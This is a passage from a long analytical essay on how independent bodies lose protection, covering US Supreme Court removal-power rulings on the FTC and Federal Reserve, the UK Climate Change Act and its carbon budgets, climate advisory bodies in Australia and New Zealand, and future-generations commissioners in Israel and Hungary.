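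In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018. In his message, he told them that their continued service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities" and did not accuse either of misconduct.

In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, again without giving a cause. Congress created the commission in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Its statute lists the same three causes for removing members as the FTC's. Three weeks before the dismissal, Trump had ordered the commission to rewrite its rules and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

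Lower courts, still bound by the 1935 decision, ordered several of the dismissed officials back to work, but the Supreme Court suspended those orders. In May 2025 it let the dismissals of Wilcox and Harris stand while their cases continued. Fortune reported that the Court set the Federal Reserve apart in that order as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), an order of 22 September, also let the FTC dismissal stand for the time being, over a dissent by Justice Elena Kagan, and the justices agreed to hear Slaughter's case before the appeals court had finished with it. ABC News' *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* counted more than 50 independent agencies and corporations whose position could depend on the outcome.

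### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion for the majority begins with the constitutional text, which places "the executive Power" in one president. Most states in the 1780s had weak governors who could act only with a council's consent. Roberts argues that the framers chose a single executive so that citizens would know whom to blame. Sotomayor agrees that there is one president but denies that he must therefore be able to dismiss every official at will. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and it leaves Congress to create the offices. Alexander Hamilton argued strongly for a single executive, yet he wrote during the ratification debates that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Roberts answers that Hamilton may have used "displace" to mean "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton attributed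 the power of removal to the president.

Roberts then argues that no president can carry out the laws alone, and that he cannot answer for subordinates he cannot dismiss. Sotomayor replies that the president could always dismiss a commissioner who neglected her work, and that Congress may weigh accountability against other values, such as continuity and impartiality. The justices disagree most deeply on this point, and the answer may depend on the subject. Voters can punish a president for a bad decision if they see the results before they next vote, but not if the harm arrives twenty years later, and continuity matters most in the second case.

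Both sides also disagreed about what the First Congress had decided. In 1789 the House debated how the heads of the first departments could be removed. Madison argued that removal was part of the executive power, which the legislature could not diminish. The House then deleted a clause describing the secretary of foreign affairs as "removable by the President", because it might imply that Congress was granting a power the President already had. Roberts reads this as settling the whole question. Sotomayor says that the House was deciding whether the Senate had to consent to removals, and that no version of the bill dealt with limits on the grounds for them. She cites scholars who agree with her on this, though they are broadly sympathetic to the majority's theory.

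Roberts's argument is stronger when he turns to the 1935 decision. The FTC now enforces some 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. One of those suits ended in a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. The Court had already acknowledged in 1988 that even the FTC's 1935 powers would count as at least partly executive. Slaughter did not claim that the modern FTC uses no executive power, so she could not defend Sutherland's reasoning as written.

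Sotomayor answers that the Court had given a better reason for the same result in the 1988 case, *Morrison v. Olson*. In that case it upheld removal protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, after asking whether the protection kept the president from doing his constitutional job. She also argues that in 1935 the FTC already investigated companies, made rules and brought enforcement actions, and that if Congress had since given it too much power, the Court could have struck down the added powers and kept the protection.

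The last question was whether to keep the precedent even if it was wrong. Roberts found that it was poorly reasoned, had unclear boundaries and fit poorly with later cases. Congress had built dozens of agencies on it, but he called their insulation from the president "precisely the problem". Sotomayor counted 140 years of such statutes, which more than a dozen presidents had accepted. She accused the majority of a "bait and switch" on Congress, because the Court had told Congress that this design was lawful, and Congress had relied on that when deciding how much power to give the agencies.

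### The exception for the Federal Reserve

In August 2025 Trump announced on social media that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. Bill Pulte of the Federal Housing Finance Agency had accused her of naming two properties as her main home, before she joined the board, to get cheaper loans. Cook denies mortgage fraud. In this case Trump claimed to have cause, so the dispute was about what the for-cause protection requires.

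Five justices sided with Cook in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). They held that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, that a governor must receive notice and some opportunity to respond before removal, and that a social media post provided neither. The attempted dismissal was therefore void. Roberts wrote that if a president could act without notice or any later judicial review, the for-cause protection would become "little more than at-will employment" (quoted in WTTW News, *Supreme Court Says Fed's Cook Can Keep Her Job for Now*, 2026).

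The government had conceded that the statute was constitutional, but the Court ruled on the question anyway and upheld the statute, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Cook's victory was otherwise narrow, and she keeps her post while the lawsuit continues. Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed that the Court had not decided whether the allegations could justify removing her after a proper hearing, according to Smith's *Supreme Court Cooked Trump’s Efforts to Remove Fed Board Member Lisa Cook* (2026).

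Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Roberts reconciled the two results by appealing to history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and both influenced the money supply. Private stockholders chose the First Bank's directors, and the president could remove only 5 of the Second Bank's 25. In his view, the founders therefore accepted that monetary policy could lie outside the president's control, and the Federal Reserve inherits that tradition. Kavanaugh added that even brief uncertainty about the Federal Reserve's independence could destabilise the economy, an argument that resembles the economists' case for delegating decisions about interest rates.

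Critics who disagree on most other points criticize this reasoning. Sotomayor joined the majority in Cook's case but sees no reason to apply the reasoning only to money. The First Congress also put the Chief Justice and the vice-president, neither of whom a president could dismiss from his main office, on a commission that managed the national debt. She asks how close a historical parallel has to be, and what happens when Congress adds new functions, such as the Federal Reserve's power to seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day.

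Justice Clarence Thomas denied in his dissent that the Federal Reserve is simply a later version of the early banks. Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, praised the dissent and mocked the idea of a category of protected agencies with only one member. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also dissenting, asked whether all the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers are connected closely enough to monetary policy. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* lists this among the questions the Court left unanswered. The Federal Reserve's supervision of banks looks much like the FTC's work, and Trump's order of February 2025 had already distinguished that role from monetary policy.

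The critics are right that the exception depends more on historical precedent than on function. Even if Congress showed that another subject needs patient, expert control as much as interest rates do, it would still need to find an eighteenth-century precedent, which most modern regulators lack.

### What the rulings leave open

The majority did not decide whether inferior officers, who work under a Senate-confirmed head, can keep removal protection. An 1886 precedent lets Congress protect some of them. But Roberts quoted Madison on a "chain of dependence" reaching down to "the lowest officers", and the government's lawyer would not deny that the logic extends that far. Jones Day (2026) expects challenges to the protections of both inferior officers and civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language could give the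 president direct control over virtually all federal employees. Presidents can also weaken civil service protection without a lawsuit, by reclassifying posts as policy-making. Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that reclassified tens of thousands of posts this way.

The majority also left specialist courts out of its ruling, such as the Tax Court, whose judges do not have the lifetime tenure of ordinary federal judges. The Court also did not settle the position of the twelve regional Federal Reserve bank presidents, who take turns voting on interest rates.

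Bodies without executive power have the strongest legal case for staying independent. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and he contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform. An advisory commission that studies a problem and reports to Congress therefore looks safe if it does not issue binding rules or penalties. The boundary is uncertain because the majority expressly declined to define executive power.

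Neither case concerned reporting duties or fixed funding. Congress can still order an agency to publish its findings, and the order binds whoever runs it, although a president can now dismiss the people who would write a frank report. In 2024 the Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's standing funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve rather than annual votes in Congress. The 2026 rulings interpret the part of the Constitution that governs the federal executive, so a governor's power to dismiss state regulators still depends on that state's law.

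### Independence lost without a vote

Congress never voted to end the independence of the FTC or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Both statutes still limited removal to three causes on the day of the ruling, but those limits no longer protected an official who exercises executive power. A majority in Congress could not have prevented this by defending the limits, because the Court objected to the limits themselves. Even a commission with strong support from both parties can lose its protection once a few new justices read the Constitution differently.

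The commissions lost their independence but kept their powers. The majority noted that in earlier cases the Court had cut out an invalid removal clause and left the rest of the statute in force. The FTC can therefore still make rules and impose penalties, but the president can remove its commissioners at will. On the day of the decision it had only two commissioners, both Republicans. Sotomayor named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies likely to become purely executive agencies, which would put reactor licensing under a president who wants more reactors built.

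The ruling gives the president control of powers that Congress meant to keep from him, which abolishing the agencies would have avoided. When Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its work stopped, but no such power passed to anyone else. Gorsuch, although he voted with the majority, thinks Congress might well have given the agencies less authority had it known that presidents would control them. He also explains that Congress will struggle to take that authority back. It granted the authority by simple majorities, but a president who wants to keep it can veto the repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

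## The United Kingdom's Climate Change Committee and carbon budgets

American commissioners lost their protection in court even though the statutes that granted it had not been repealed. In the United Kingdom the danger comes from Parliament, because judges cannot strike down an Act but a simple majority there can repeal one, however important. The Climate Change Act 2008, which limits the country's greenhouse gas emissions decades ahead and created an expert committee to advise on them, therefore depends on political support. It has lasted through seven changes of prime minister, but in October 2025 the Conservatives, who had helped to bring it about, promised to repeal it.

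### A law that both main parties wanted credit for

Two campaigners at the environmental group Friends of the Earth, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, drafted the first version of the Climate Change Act in early 2005. They wanted emissions limits covering five years at a time instead of goals for single years, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025), a history and defence of the Act by a British climate news site. Three backbench MPs, one each from Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats, introduced the draft in Parliament that July. The Labour government saw no need for a new law.

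Competition between the parties changed ministers' minds. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and used climate policy to improve his party's image. In September 2006 he published his own draft bill. A former aide to David Miliband, then environment secretary, recalled him saying that Labour could not be the only major party against the idea. The government promised a bill that November. In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for the bill, including 131 Conservatives, and five Conservatives voted against it.

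Cameron wanted an independent commission that could adjust the country's targets itself, which would have made it an agency. Labour insisted that ministers keep that decision, so Parliament created the Climate Change Committee as a watchdog instead.

### How a carbon budget becomes law

The Act requires the energy secretary to ensure that net emissions in 2050, meaning what the country emits minus what it removes from the atmosphere, are at least 100 per cent below their 1990 level. The original proposal was a cut of 60 per cent, which soon became 80. Theresa May's Conservative government raised it to 100 per cent, or net zero, in 2019, which required both houses of Parliament to approve an order but did not require a new Act.

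Today's ministers are unlikely to be held accountable for the 2050 target, so the Act divides the period into five-year carbon budgets, each a legal cap on total emissions. Because the cap covers five years, lower emissions in a mild winter can offset higher emissions in a cold one. A cap on total emissions also makes sense because warming depends on cumulative emissions. The government must set each budget about twelve years before it starts, which gives companies time to plan. But the ministers who propose a cap are seldom the ones who have to meet it, so they risk little by proposing an ambitious one.

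The committee first recommends a level for each carbon budget. Ministers must then weigh factors including climate science, available technology, the economy, the public finances and the effect on households that struggle to heat their homes. Smeeton notes in *Analysis*, a briefing for a think tank that favours climate action, that ministers may choose a higher or lower level than the committee's. If they do, they must publish their reasons.

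In February 2025 the Climate Change Committee recommended that the seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, be set 87 per cent below 1990 levels. At the government's invitation, the Environmental Audit Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise environmental policy, opened an inquiry that September. Its report, *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026), was published on 4 March and supported the recommended figure. According to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*, the MPs cautioned that the public might withdraw its consent if the costs came early and fell unevenly while the benefits came late. They also thought that decisions such as airport expansion made net zero look like a "conditional ambition rather than a binding national obligation".

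The energy secretary, Ed Miliband, laid the draft order before the Commons on 2 June. Miliband (2026) accepted the committee's advice and set the cap at 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. That averages 107 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of the country's 2025 emissions.

Miliband also published an official assessment of the costs and benefits of different budget levels, but not the policies that would meet the one he chose. The Act requires a delivery plan as soon as is reasonably practicable after the budget is set. Rishi Sunak, as prime minister in 2023, had argued that MPs should consider the plan and the target together. He had a fair point, since it is easier to vote for a number than for the changes to boilers and cars needed to meet it. The government answers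 that a sound package of policies takes time to develop and agree.

A carbon budget has no force until both houses of Parliament approve it, whereas the American base closures went ahead unless Congress stopped them. In 2021 a small committee of MPs considered the sixth budget, and the full Commons never debated it. The full Commons did debate the seventh, on 24 June 2026, and approved it by 238 votes to 94 (CIBSE Journal, *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*). Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it (Holder, *'A decisive moment': MPs back new 2040 climate target*), while the Conservatives and Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, opposed it.

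The government moved two linked measures in the same debate, according to the official record (Hansard, 2026). One includes the UK's share of emissions from international flights and shipping in carbon budgets from the sixth onwards. The other requires the UK to meet the fifth budget without buying credits for emissions cuts made abroad.

### When the plan falls short

Once a budget is law, ministers must prepare policies that will enable the country to meet it and report them to Parliament. Campaigners can ask the High Court to check whether ministers have done so.

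Boris Johnson's government set the sixth budget, for 2033 to 2037, at 78 per cent below 1990 levels and published its net zero strategy in October 2021. Friends of the Earth and other groups sued, and in July 2022 the High Court ruled the strategy unlawful. The policies officials could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the cuts required, but officials had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute or how the government would make up the difference. Parliament had not been told either.

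The government published a revised plan in March 2023, and in May 2024 the court ruled it unlawful too. This time the minister had assumed that every policy would deliver in full, without enough information about the risk that some would not. The court gave the government until May 2025 to produce another version, then extended the deadline to October 2025 because of the general election.

In both cases, the judges required ministers to show that their plan could meet a target that Parliament had already approved. They did not tell ministers which policies to adopt and, unlike judges in Germany and the Netherlands, they did not question the target itself. Conservative ministers breached this legal duty with their weak plans, and the duty still bound the Labour government that followed, which had to replace them.

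The plan that replaced the 2023 plan was more realistic but no more ambitious. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) found that credible policies backed a larger share of the necessary cuts than a year earlier, but that the new plan projected slower cuts from road transport and buildings than its predecessor. The slower cuts partly reflected slow progress with heat pumps and other technologies, and partly weaker policies, such as less help for low-income households to insulate their homes.

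The court's remedy is also slow. More than three years passed between the first ruling and the plan of October 2025.

### The duty to respond in practice

The committee reports to Parliament every year on whether the country is on course. The government must respond to the committee's recommendations by 15 October but does not have to accept them. Ministers often reject them, as Carbon Brief notes of the advice on diets and airport expansion.

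Ministers have followed the Climate Change Committee's advice more readily when the costs arrive later. They adopted its exact figure for a carbon budget that begins in 2038. But its main recommendation for several years has been to remove the cost of environmental and social policies from electricity bills now, so that people have a reason to switch from gas boilers to heat pumps. By June 2026 the government had moved some of those costs, but the committee thought this was not enough to persuade many households. In November, MPs on the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee complained in *ESNZ Committee sets deadlines for Government action* that ministers had failed to act on clear advice about preparing the country for a hotter climate, work that also needs money now.

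A minister who must reply to the committee every autumn cannot claim to be unaware of the problem, and the opposition and the press get a yearly list of what the government has not done. But a government can meet this duty with a polite refusal, and the Act sets no penalty for repeating the same refusal every year.

### Has the Act cut emissions?

In *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (2021), Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan studied how members of Parliament used the committee's work in debates, and interviewed experts on climate policy. Politicians of different parties treated the committee as a trusted source of information, and the experts thought it had made the debate better informed. This is good evidence that a watchdog can hold Parliament's attention, but weaker evidence that it changes decisions, because an MP may quote a report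 and then vote as before. The experts may also overrate the institutions they deal with.

The United Kingdom met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, and is well on track to meet the fourth. Its emissions in 2025 were half their 1990 level.

Luck and other policies explain part of this. The first budget covered the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, when factories and households used less energy, and the third covered the pandemic. In 2019 the committee advised ministers not to carry the unused part of the second budget forward, because little of it resulted from policy. Electricity supply accounts for almost half of the reduction in emissions since 2008, as wind and solar farms grew and power companies burned less coal. By 2025 emissions from coal power had fallen to zero. Governments used tools outside the Act to achieve this, including a carbon tax on power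 generation and long-term contracts for wind farms. The Act gave them a reason to use those tools, but countries without carbon budgets have also moved away from coal.

Industrial closures also cut emissions. National emissions fell by about 7.5 million tonnes in 2025. Industry's fell by 5.4 million tonnes, of which iron and steel accounted for 3.2 million, according to Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026), an account of the committee's report. The fall in iron and steel came mainly from the closure of the blast furnaces at Port Talbot in Wales, which an electric furnace will replace with the help of a £500 million government grant. Such a reduction counts towards meeting a British carbon budget even if the steel is then imported.

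The committee is less confident about the next decade. Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, the UK has promised to cut emissions to 68 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030. The committee found credible plans for 44 per cent of the cuts still required and plans with only some risks for another 15 per cent. The government had no policy for a further 17 per cent.

The measures in the October 2025 plan would nevertheless be enough, if they work, to meet the sixth carbon budget, although that is the more distant target. The most likely reason is that a British court can enforce the carbon budget, as ministers had learned twice, but cannot enforce the Paris pledge in the same way. If so, the legal duty changes what governments put in their plans, though it is less certain that it changes what they will do. To meet the sixth budget, the plan relies on rapidly expanding industrial methods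 for removing carbon dioxide from the air after 2030, and the committee found little detail on how the government would do this.

### The case for repeal

Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, announced the repeal pledge on 2 October 2025. The party's briefing for supporters, *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), sets out a plan to abolish the Act and the committee and adopt an energy strategy that puts cheap energy first. A Conservative government would stay in the Paris Agreement. Reform UK, which led the opinion polls at the time, had already promised to "ditch net-zero".

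Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, was due to ask the Commons on 2 September 2026 for permission to introduce a bill to repeal the Climate Change Act 2008, according to UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026). The party dropped the plan the night before. Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who opposes repeal, suggests in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that the reason may have been procedural, since ten minute rule motions are for backbenchers and Bowie had just become shadow energy secretary. Parliament's website also lists a *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026), a private member's bill of a type that an MP can present without a debate. Neither bill could have passed against a Labour majority, so the Act's future depends on the next general election.

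The Conservatives object mainly to the cost. They say British industry pays the highest energy prices in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that the targets force ministers to choose policies that make people poorer. Defenders of the Act blame the price of gas. Smeeton cites the trade body UK Steel, which attributes most of the gap between British and European electricity prices to Britain's reliance on gas power. He also cites an industry estimate that policy costs make up 6.5 per cent of a typical energy bill.

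The committee puts the net cost of reaching net zero at £116 billion over 25 years, or about £70 per person a year. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent fiscal forecaster, estimates that 3°C of global warming could cost the UK 8 per cent of its economy by the early 2070s. Britain produces only about 1 per cent of global emissions and cannot prevent that warming by itself, so the two figures are not a straightforward comparison of the costs of acting and not acting.

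The argument therefore depends on whether other countries act as well. The Conservatives say that the rest of the world is not following Britain's lead. Carbon Brief counts 69 countries with framework climate laws, up from four in 2008, and some of these laws, including New Zealand's, explicitly follow the British model. It also notes that countries with 1 per cent of global emissions or less together produce about a third of the total, so a large share of emissions would go uncut if each of them decided it was too small to matter. But framework laws are easier to pass than to carry out, and Donald Trump's government has abandoned the American net zero target.

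The Conservatives also complain that the Act counts only emissions inside the country's borders, so closing a chemicals plant helps to meet the target even if another country then makes the chemicals. The figures for 2025 give this some support. Smeeton answers that British industry was shrinking long before the Act. Industrial employment fell from 8.6 million people in 1970 to 3.9 million in 2002. The Act therefore did not start the decline, but climate policy may have added to it since.

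The party's weakest argument is that the Act takes away democratic choice by putting energy policy in the hands of an unelected committee. The committee advises, but ministers decide and Parliament votes. Cameron's Conservatives were the ones who wanted to give the committee executive powers. A stronger complaint is that a cap set in 2026 will constrain ministers in 2038 who had no say in it. But those ministers can ask Parliament to change the law, and the party's repeal pledge shows that voters still have a choice.

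The party also wants to end what it calls "eco-lawfare", and says that legal challenges based on the Act have delayed a high-speed railway, a third runway at Heathrow and a road-building programme. The challengers lost all three cases it cites. Unsuccessful challenges still cause delay and expense, which is the party's point, but its examples do not show judges using the Act to stop big projects.

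Repealing the Climate Change Act would require a bill to pass both houses. Estelle Dehon, a barrister consulted by Carbon Brief, believes that repealing it without similar commitments in its place would breach the UK's obligations under the climate treaties and human rights law. The UK's trade agreement with the European Union also contains rules against weakening climate protection. The Conservatives reply that the Paris Agreement does not require countries to put their targets into domestic law. None of these treaties would stop Parliament from passing the bill, though they could make repeal more expensive.

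### Why the agreement lasted and why it broke

For its first fifteen years, the Act required little change from most voters because the emissions cuts came largely from power stations. Households could use electricity in the same way whether it came from coal or wind. Now 93 per cent of emissions come from outside the electricity sector, and reducing them means changing people's cars and boilers.

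The Act's flexibility also protected it. Ministers who disliked the committee's advice on flying could ignore it, so they had no need to attack the law. Governments kept setting budgets on the legal timetable, even under prime ministers with little interest in the subject. Both main parties could claim the Act as their own. As energy secretary, the Conservative Claire Coutinho wrote of her government's "unwavering commitment" to its emissions targets, but eighteen months later, in opposition, she compared the Act to the central planning of the 1970s.

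Another Commons committee, the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, concludes in *Zero sum game* (2026) that the consensus has broken down because a gas price shock and the rising cost of living turned public opinion, and people blamed the move to clean energy instead of the fossil fuels that had caused the crisis. This explains the timing well, but it is also the explanation that suits the Act's supporters. The MPs also think the words "net zero" have become a distraction, which makes the problem sound more like one of communication than of cost.

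Party competition probably matters just as much. It led to the Act but later worked against it. In 2006 the Conservatives hoped to win moderate voters by promising more than Labour on climate. By 2025 they were losing voters to Reform UK, and their briefing included a prepared answer to the charge that they were moving to the right.

Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister in June 2026. His successor, Andy Burnham, reaffirmed the 2050 target in September, according to Eastern Eye's *Why has ‘net zero’ become such a political headache for Britain?*. A repeal pledge can still do harm before any election. The committee's chair, Nigel Topping, told journalists that "U-turns are really damaging to inward investment confidence". This is consistent with Kydland and Prescott's point that people's decisions today depend partly on the policies they expect in the future.

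### Three bodies that fared worse

Australia's Labor government set up a Climate Commission in February 2011, headed by the scientist Tim Flannery, to explain climate science to the public. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition won the September 2013 election and closed the commission on 19 September, the day after taking office. It did not need a vote in Parliament because the commission had no statute of its own. Within days, the commissioners relaunched it as the Climate Council, a charity funded by donations with no official role.

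Abbott also wanted to abolish the Climate Change Authority, which advises the Australian government on emissions targets. Parliament had created it by statute in 2011, so he needed the Senate's agreement, which he never got. The authority survived with fewer staff and less influence. Because Abbott wanted to close both bodies at the same time, the difference in outcome comes close to a natural experiment on how well a statute protects an agency.

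New Zealand's Parliament also created its Climate Change Commission by statute, in November 2019, with support from both main parties. The commission is an independent Crown entity, a public body separate from ministers, and has a legal duty to advise "successive governments" (Climate Change Commission, *Monitoring report*, 2026). A government led by the conservative National Party kept the commission but proposed to narrow its role.

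The public broadcaster RNZ (2025) reported that in November 2025 ministers rejected the commission's advice to strengthen the 2050 target so that the country would remove more carbon than it emits. A law passed that December weakened the 2050 target for methane, the main gas from livestock. It also ended the requirement that the carbon trading scheme be consistent with the country's Paris pledges.

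The government introduced a second bill on 15 July 2026, under which the commission would no longer advise on policy before the government writes an emissions plan. Ministers now have three months to answer the commission's yearly monitoring report, and the bill would let them answer at any time in the calendar year. The Ministry for the Environment's *About the amendment Bill* (2026) describes these changes as a way to remove duplication. It adds that the commission would still advise on emissions budgets and monitor progress, and that ministers could still ask it for advice on plans.

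Critics suspect another motive. The commission had found the government's second emissions plan inadequate, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought ministers were cutting its role because they disliked its advice. The law professor Barry Barton, writing for RNZ, argued that the changes go against the law's purpose of holding governments to account. The evidence does not settle the motive, but the commission would lose its guaranteed say on current policy while still advising on distant emissions totals. British ministers also find advice on current policy the hardest to take.

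The commission still has some influence. In August 2026 the government dropped a plan to review the carbon trading scheme's settings every two years instead of annually, after the commission and others objected. Around the same time the ACT party, one of National's partners, revived its policy of abolishing the commission, according to the Otago Daily Times' *ACT policy to disestablish Climate Change Commission revived*.

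| Body | Created | Legal footing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Committee | 2008 | Act of Parliament | Intact, but the Conservatives promise to abolish it |
| Climate Commission, Australia | 2011 | None of its own | New government closed it within a day, in 2013 |
| Climate Change Authority, Australia | 2011 | Act of Parliament | Survived because the Senate did not agree to repeal, but shrank |
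| Climate Change Commission, New Zealand | 2019 | Act of Parliament, as an independent Crown entity | A 2026 bill would narrow its role and loosen the duty to respond |

New Zealanders voted on 7 November 2026. The final count, published on 27 November in Te Ao Māori News' *LIVE* (2026), gave National and its partners 65 seats and the opposing parties 65. What happens to the bill now depends largely on the Opportunity Party, whose seven seats could decide which side governs.

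## Israel and Hungary: future-generations commissioners abolished and weakened

Climate advisers work on one subject that campaigners and industries already care about. Israel in 2001 and Hungary in 2008 each gave an official the less familiar job of speaking for future generations. Neither office kept its powers beyond its first holder.

### A commissioner inside the Knesset

Joseph Lapid, a member of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, proposed a commission for future generations in October 2000, and the Knesset created it in March 2001. The Knesset's *Commission For Future Generations* (2016) contains the commission's account of its work and a translation of the law. The law covered twelve fields, including health, education, the economy and technology, and a parliamentary committee could add others. It did not cover defence or foreign affairs. The only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a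 judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee.

The Knesset's staff sent Shoham every bill, and its committees sent him the regulations that ministers asked them to approve. If he thought a measure mattered for future generations, he notified the Speaker or the committee, and the committee's chair had to invite him to its debates and give him reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion. A summary of the opinion went to the full Knesset along with the bill, but members were free to ignore it.

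Shoham could demand documents from any body that the state comptroller audits, including ministries, local authorities and state companies. A minister could refuse if disclosure might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety, but had to hand over whatever was harmless. The political scientist Graham Smith notes in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations* (2019) that this right often gave the commissioner material the public would not normally see. He considers the right to reasonable time more significant, because it allowed the commissioner to delay legislation.

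Shoham rarely used that power, and only informally, because open delays would have antagonised every party. The commission's procedures also let a committee agree changes to a bill with him in advance, in which case he did not submit an opinion. Working behind the scenes was probably the most effective way to use the power, but voters could not see what he had achieved.

For the same reason, it is hard to tell how much he changed. He sat on the steering committee for a mandatory pension law, after wrong forecasts had left pension funds in deficit. He also worked on a bill to regulate development and conservation along the Mediterranean coast. He wanted a law to stop the government from signing certain trade agreements before assessing their effect on sustainability. The commission's account describes these projects but not which clauses changed because of him.

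### Why the Knesset left the post empty

On paper, the commissioner was well protected. He served a renewable five-year term, and the Speaker could dismiss him only for improper conduct, permanent incapacity or a serious conviction, and only with the consent of the Knesset's House Committee. His budget had its own line in the Knesset's accounts.

None of this protected the post when Shoham's term ended in 2006, because nobody needed to dismiss him. The law told the Knesset to appoint the next commissioner around the end of the term "if at all possible", but set no consequence if it did not. The Speaker appointed no one. That October the chair of the governing coalition, Avigdor Yitzhaki, asked the House Committee to fast-track a bill abolishing the post, according to the minutes of the meeting, *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2006).

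Smith cites a 2013 review by the Knesset's research centre, which found that the main reasons members gave for closing the commission were its cost and a feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. Shoham saw a backlash that grew as the press paid him more attention. Some religious politicians also suspected him of a secular bias and asked what entitled him to speak for the unborn. In *The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations* (2015), a report for the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, Smith adds that the office depended too heavily on Shoham's personality, so both fell out of favour when the administration changed.

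The commission also had little support in parliament. When Shoham presented his annual report to the sub-committee responsible for his office in August 2004, the chair was the only member who attended, according to the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 3 מישיבת ועדת המשנה לעניין נציב הדורות הבאים לכנסת* (2004).

In November 2010, when the post had been empty for about four years, the House Committee considered another bill to abolish it. The sponsors were the committee's chair, Yariv Levin, and Moshe Gafni. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010) records Gafni's argument that legal advisers, the state comptroller and the Supreme Court already constrained legislators, and that the commissioner added one more unelected restraint. He also said that the Knesset was breaking its own law by leaving the post vacant, and that the honest course was to repeal the law. Rachel Adatto, whose opposition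 party Kadima supported the bill, thought the commission had become unnecessary because the environment ministry was stronger and more legislators cared about the subject.

Gafni had suggested that the Knesset's research centre could do the commissioner's job. Dov Khenin, who opposed the bill, replied that the centre supplies information, whereas a commissioner presents a point of view. Levin agreed that this was the main point of disagreement. Shoham, who attended as a guest, said he did not object to removing the delay clause. The national student union and an umbrella body for environmental groups sent representatives and had prepared a proposal for a smaller commission.

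The offer came too late. The Knesset abolished the office in a 2010 amendment, according to the notes to a bill that five members introduced to restore it, the Knesset's *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021* (2021). Their bill would give the commissioner a single seven-year term and drop the right to reasonable time. Naama Lazimi's bill, the Knesset's *הצעת חוק הגנה על זכויות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ג–2023* (2023), goes further. The head of her proposed council could describe the likely consequences of a decision but not take a position for or against it. This would calm legislators who resented Shoham's interference, but it would also give up what Khenin thought a research centre could not provide.

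### Hungary's commissioner and his deputy status

Shoham told the committee in 2010 that Hungary had set up its own office because of Israel's experience. But Hungary used a different model, an ombudsman who investigates the public's complaints against the authorities. Parliament amended its ombudsman law in 2007, and Sándor Fülöp became parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008. He dealt mainly with the environment.

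Fülöp could investigate complaints and advise on bills. If he believed that a national or local law breached the constitution, he could take it to the Constitutional Court or the supreme court. He could also suspend administrative actions on the same ground, which would have let him stop a project before it caused damage.

Fülöp never used the power of suspension. His staff was too small to defend suspension orders, and he thought that using the power would shift his office from overseeing government to governing. Officials still knew that he could use it, and Smith calls it a threat, but there is little evidence of its effect because he never used it.

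Most of Fülöp's agenda came from complaints. His office received more than 200 substantive ones a year, so he told Smith there was "no need to invent new problems". He preferred to work directly with local communities instead of through campaign groups. He argued that the constitutional right to a healthy environment required that the public have access to environmental information and a say in decisions. In several high-profile cases he clashed with wealthy supporters of Fidesz, the right-wing party that came to power under Viktor Orbán in 2010.

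Fidesz adopted a new constitution in 2011 that removed many of the state's checks and balances. Under it, the commissioner became a deputy, with a tiny staff, to a single general ombudsman. The deputy can no longer open an investigation or issue an opinion without the general ombudsman's agreement. Most observers had expected the office to disappear. Smith, relying on an interview, attributes its survival to the government reinterpreting environmental protection as a nationalist cause.

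The deputy's power now depends on who the general ombudsman is. One of them, Ákos Kozma, was so passive that Hungary's ombudsman system was downgraded, according to *Hungary’s Democratic Transition Faces a Structural Obstacle*, an analysis by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group. A deputy who wanted to challenge the government would have needed Kozma's consent, whereas Fülöp could take a law to the Constitutional Court without asking anyone. Kozma later became a judge on that court.

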